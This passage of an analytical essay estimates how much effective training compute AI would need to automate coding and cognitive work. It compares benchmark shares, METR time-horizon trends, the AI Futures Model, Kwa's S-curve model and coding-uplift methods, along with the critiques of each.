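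The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three collections of professional tasks in February 2026. The top scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, and 74% on a set drawn from 44 occupations. Treating each score as the share of work AI could do, and keeping Davidson's gap, would give compute requirements that span nearly four orders of magnitude. Brand and Burnham don't think even a top score would mean AI could replace whole jobs, since the tasks come with clear instructions and lack the back-and-forth of an actual workplace.

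Anyone repeating Crox's calculation for late 2026 therefore has to choose from a wide range of shares. With 1.4e29 FLOP of effective compute and his distance of six OOMs, a share of 5% gives a requirement of about 1e34, 20% gives 1.4e33 and 50% gives 4e31, all in 2022-FLOP. The acceleration at Anthropic could raise these requirements. If effective compute grew by twice as many OOMs as usual for a year, the leading models have twelve times more of it, and each requirement is twelve times higher. The evidence that AI can do a larger share of the work than Davidson expected is thus also evidence that reaching that share took more effective compute.

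## Estimates from the length of tasks AI can complete

The length of the tasks AI can complete is easier to measure than the share of work it can do. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, used task length to estimate a compute requirement without relying on facts about brains. Its AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute needed to train an automated coder, which is AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers.

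The group had come to trust benchmark trends more than comparisons with the brain, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls METR's measurements of task length the best benchmark available for the purpose. The group thinks it is reasonable to extend that trend for at least a few years, but wouldn't confidently extend it for thirty. One of the developers told a critic that the model uses task length only to set the requirement for an automated coder, and that an estimate from Bio Anchors could be used instead.

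### What METR measures

METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

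*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success grew at a similar rate but were about five times shorter.

The measurements are imprecise, especially for the best models. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, is about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks.

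### From a horizon to a compute requirement

METR plots horizons against calendar time, but estimating a compute requirement means plotting them against effective compute. The AI Futures Project therefore simulates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, then replaces each date on METR's trend with the simulated effective compute for that date. It extends the new trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder and reads off the effective compute at that point.

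The required task length is a matter of judgement. The model uses 80% horizons, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, set the requirement at about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo set it at three years. Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, thought both figures were far more than AI would need before coding stopped being the bottleneck in research. Kokotajlo agreed with him about the 125-year figure. Another commenter defended a very long horizon as an allowance for the tacit knowledge that programmers pick up on the job.

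The model also needs to know whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much additional compute as the one before. If the next doubling takes c OOMs of effective compute, and each later one takes g times as many OOMs as its predecessor, the total is:

OOMs needed = c × (1 + g + g² + …), with one term for each doubling

The write-ups of the model report dates and don't state the requirement in FLOP, so the compute figures here are illustrative and not taken from them. They start from an 80% horizon of one hour at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Carrying Crox's estimate for late-2024 models forward a year gives about 8e28 2020-FLOP for the leading models at that point. The write-ups give a median doubling time of 5.5 months for the horizon at that time. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the next doubling takes about 0.5 orders of magnitude more effective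 compute.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from one hour | Every doubling equally hard | Each takes 5% fewer OOMs than the last | Each takes 10% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2,000 working hours) | 11.0 | 2e34 | 1.4e33 | 2e32 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 1.2e35 | 4e33 | 3e32 |
| 125 years | 17.9 | 6e37 | 7e34 | 1.2e33 |

The results span more than five orders of magnitude, from well below Davidson's 1e36 to well above it, even though they all use the same measurements. Choosing a task length of 125 years instead of one year changes the compute requirement by less than one order of magnitude if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, but by 3.5 orders of magnitude if doublings don't get easier.

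In April 2026, AI Futures Project revised two of these inputs. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. From the table's starting point, the two changes lower the requirement from 1.2e35 to 7e32 FLOP if every doubling is equally hard, or from 3e32 to 2e31 if each is 10% easier. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter doubling time, which is based on METR's data.

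A faster trend in task length lowers the compute requirement only if effective compute hasn't also grown faster. AI Futures Project later corrected a mistake of this kind. Its model had assumed that human researchers alone produced recent progress, when AI was probably already helping. Effective compute had therefore grown faster than the simulation implied, so each doubling of task length had taken more of it, and the old method would have set the requirement too low.

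### Whether each doubling gets easier

The argument for expecting doublings to get easier is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which doubling at a steady pace can never reach. In the table's last column, even an infinite horizon takes only 4.9 OOMs, or about 7e33 FLOP.

One commenter objected that this argument is about METR's scale, not coding, because horizons may rise sharply as effective compute grows without changing how much compute a model needs to replace programmers. The developers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a model is an automated coder, and that users can add a gap for any extra compute needed after a model reaches that horizon.

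The objection seems right if someone chooses the required horizon and the shape of the trend separately. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, saying that if he switched to a steady exponential, he would be interpreting horizons differently and isn't sure he should keep the same required horizon. So perhaps nobody should combine a 125-year requirement with equally hard doublings, as the table's highest figure does.

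The data so far are weak evidence about very long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may have come from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, and the result gives no evidence that doublings get easier beyond it. But a year of work is over a hundred times longer than METR's longest tasks in 2025, which a commenter put at about 16 hours.

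Another critic questioned whether the calculation should use compute. The critic argued that Moore's law fit computer chips better when plotted against time than against the industry's investment, and that METR's trend might behave the same way. If it does, the trend can't be used to estimate how much compute is required. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter the trend somewhat if a massive one would break it. A third participant cited a study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

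In Kwa's view, horizons are too poorly defined to settle how fast they will grow. He found that changing this one input moved the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use horizons. The share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve:

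Share automated = 1 ÷ (1 + (E½ ÷ E)^v)

E is effective compute, E½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Automating 99% of the tasks takes 99^(1/v) times E½. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 and the share of tasks AI could automate in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, which he describes as educated guesses. With those ranges, AI could do 99% of AI research with 3 to 10 OOMs more effective compute than the best models had then. The midpoints of both ranges give 6.3 OOMs, or about 1.6e35 2020-FLOP from the same starting point as in the table.

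This is surprisingly close to Davidson's number, given that it isn't based on the brain or on horizons. However, Kwa chose cautious assumptions, and his curve never reaches 100%, so in his model no finite amount of compute automates everything. The AI Futures Model avoids this by letting its curve level off at 105%. Kwa calls that figure somewhat arbitrary, and using 101% instead would make the distance from the curve's midpoint to full automation about 50% longer.

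### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project shared some of these doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They kept the horizon method but added two others, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

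A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases by about 1.9 orders of magnitude in that time, which puts the requirement at roughly 3e31 2020-FLOP.

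The full model works slightly differently, using a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. Today's uplift determines one point on the curve, and the rate at which uplift is rising determines its steepness. The model then calculates the capability level at which the curve reaches 100%.

Uplift estimates come from real work, but they vary widely. METR's experiment with software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the simplified method, an uplift of 1.04 gives 4e33 FLOP and an uplift of 4 gives 6e30. The growth rate is also uncertain because it relies partly on a rise from 1.25 to 4 in Anthropic's surveys over seven months, and the earlier figure is the median for a group of heavy users while the later one is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues allow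 for some bias and use a slower rate than the surveys imply.

A reader also asked how any speed-up could show that a company no longer needs programmers. Multiplying the output of zero programmers by twenty still gives zero, so a large speed-up doesn't prove that AI can work alone. The full model assumes that it eventually can, because of the curve that passes 100%.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. According to AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. A forecaster has to guess how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder, and making that guess ten times higher raises the requirement about tenfold. Revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and how much compute a company devotes to customers.

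All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the same people chose the inputs and say they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Their published dates are also far from precise, with 80% ranges for the automated coder of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to 2070 for Lifland.

Three months later, the model's forecast of progress turned out to have been too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the observed speedup. In many of these, AI presumably becomes useful at a lower level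 of effective compute than they had assumed, so the compute requirement should fall as well. However, they report the result as dates rather than compute, and they hadn't reached a firm view of what the model got wrong.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. According to the METR note, they are self-contained, success is well defined, and none involves a back-and-forth with another person. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone for three years with no supervision, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. Some work is also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a horizon at 99% reliability.

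*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR had the models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

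The effect on the compute requirement depends on how much longer AI's time horizons are on METR's scale than on companies' internal work, and estimates of this gap differ. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as the figures OpenAI published about its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing. Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that the gap for companies' internal tasks is only a factor of two or three and sees little sign that it is growing rapidly. It also finds that horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's own tasks.

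If the required horizon must hold for real work, and each doubling takes 0.5 OOMs of compute, a gap of 33 times adds about 2.5 OOMs to the requirement, while a gap of two or three times adds less than one. The smaller correction can't be dismissed, because Naam's ratios rely on extrapolated horizons and an 80% success rate may be impossible to reach on internal tasks that nobody could have completed as described.

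The AI Futures Project accepts that benchmarks are only a proxy and their trends sometimes break. Users of the model can add a compute gap to account for messy work, though a required horizon of years on tidy tasks may already partly account for it. Giving more weight to uplift is a better solution, because programmers who use AI at work encounter whatever the benchmark leaves out.

### From coding to all cognitive work

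An automated coder only has to replace a company's programmers, not choose which experiments to run, practise law or design buildings. The model therefore also tracks research taste, which is how well AI sets research directions and chooses and interprets experiments. Taste improves as effective compute grows, until AI matches the best human researcher and can take over AI research completely.

The milestone closest to Davidson's AGI, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), comes later still. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice, it has to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. This standard requires more skill than Davidson's, which is set at the level of an ordinary professional, but it leaves out the last 5% of jobs.

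*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gets from AI research to all other cognitive work by assuming that general ability rises along with research taste, a translation it describes as very rough. Horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. If each doubling takes 0.5 OOMs in both fields, AI needs about three more OOMs to reach a given horizon on visual tasks than on software. The requirement for all cognitive work could therefore be well above the one for coding, even if no tasks are unusually hard to automate.

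The authors haven't published a figure for all cognitive work that can be compared with 1e36. They report when each simulation reaches TED-AI but not how much effective compute it took, which can't be inferred from the date. In November they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but such an early date is compatible with a requirement of 1e32 or, with fast enough acceleration, 1e36. In many of their simulations AI also improves its own algorithms very quickly, and effective compute could then rise by many orders of magnitude within a year.

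The unit is another obstacle, because the model counts effective compute relative to present-day training methods, not 2020 methods. Since August, the model's website has shown Epoch's capabilities index by default. AI Futures Project explains that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

An estimate for the automated coder can still give a rough lower limit, since AI that can do all cognitive work must also be able to program. With Kokotajlo's uplift figures, that limit is about 3e31 2020-FLOP. This is evidence against his own 2021 estimate of 3e29, but it is compatible with both Crox's estimate and Davidson's.
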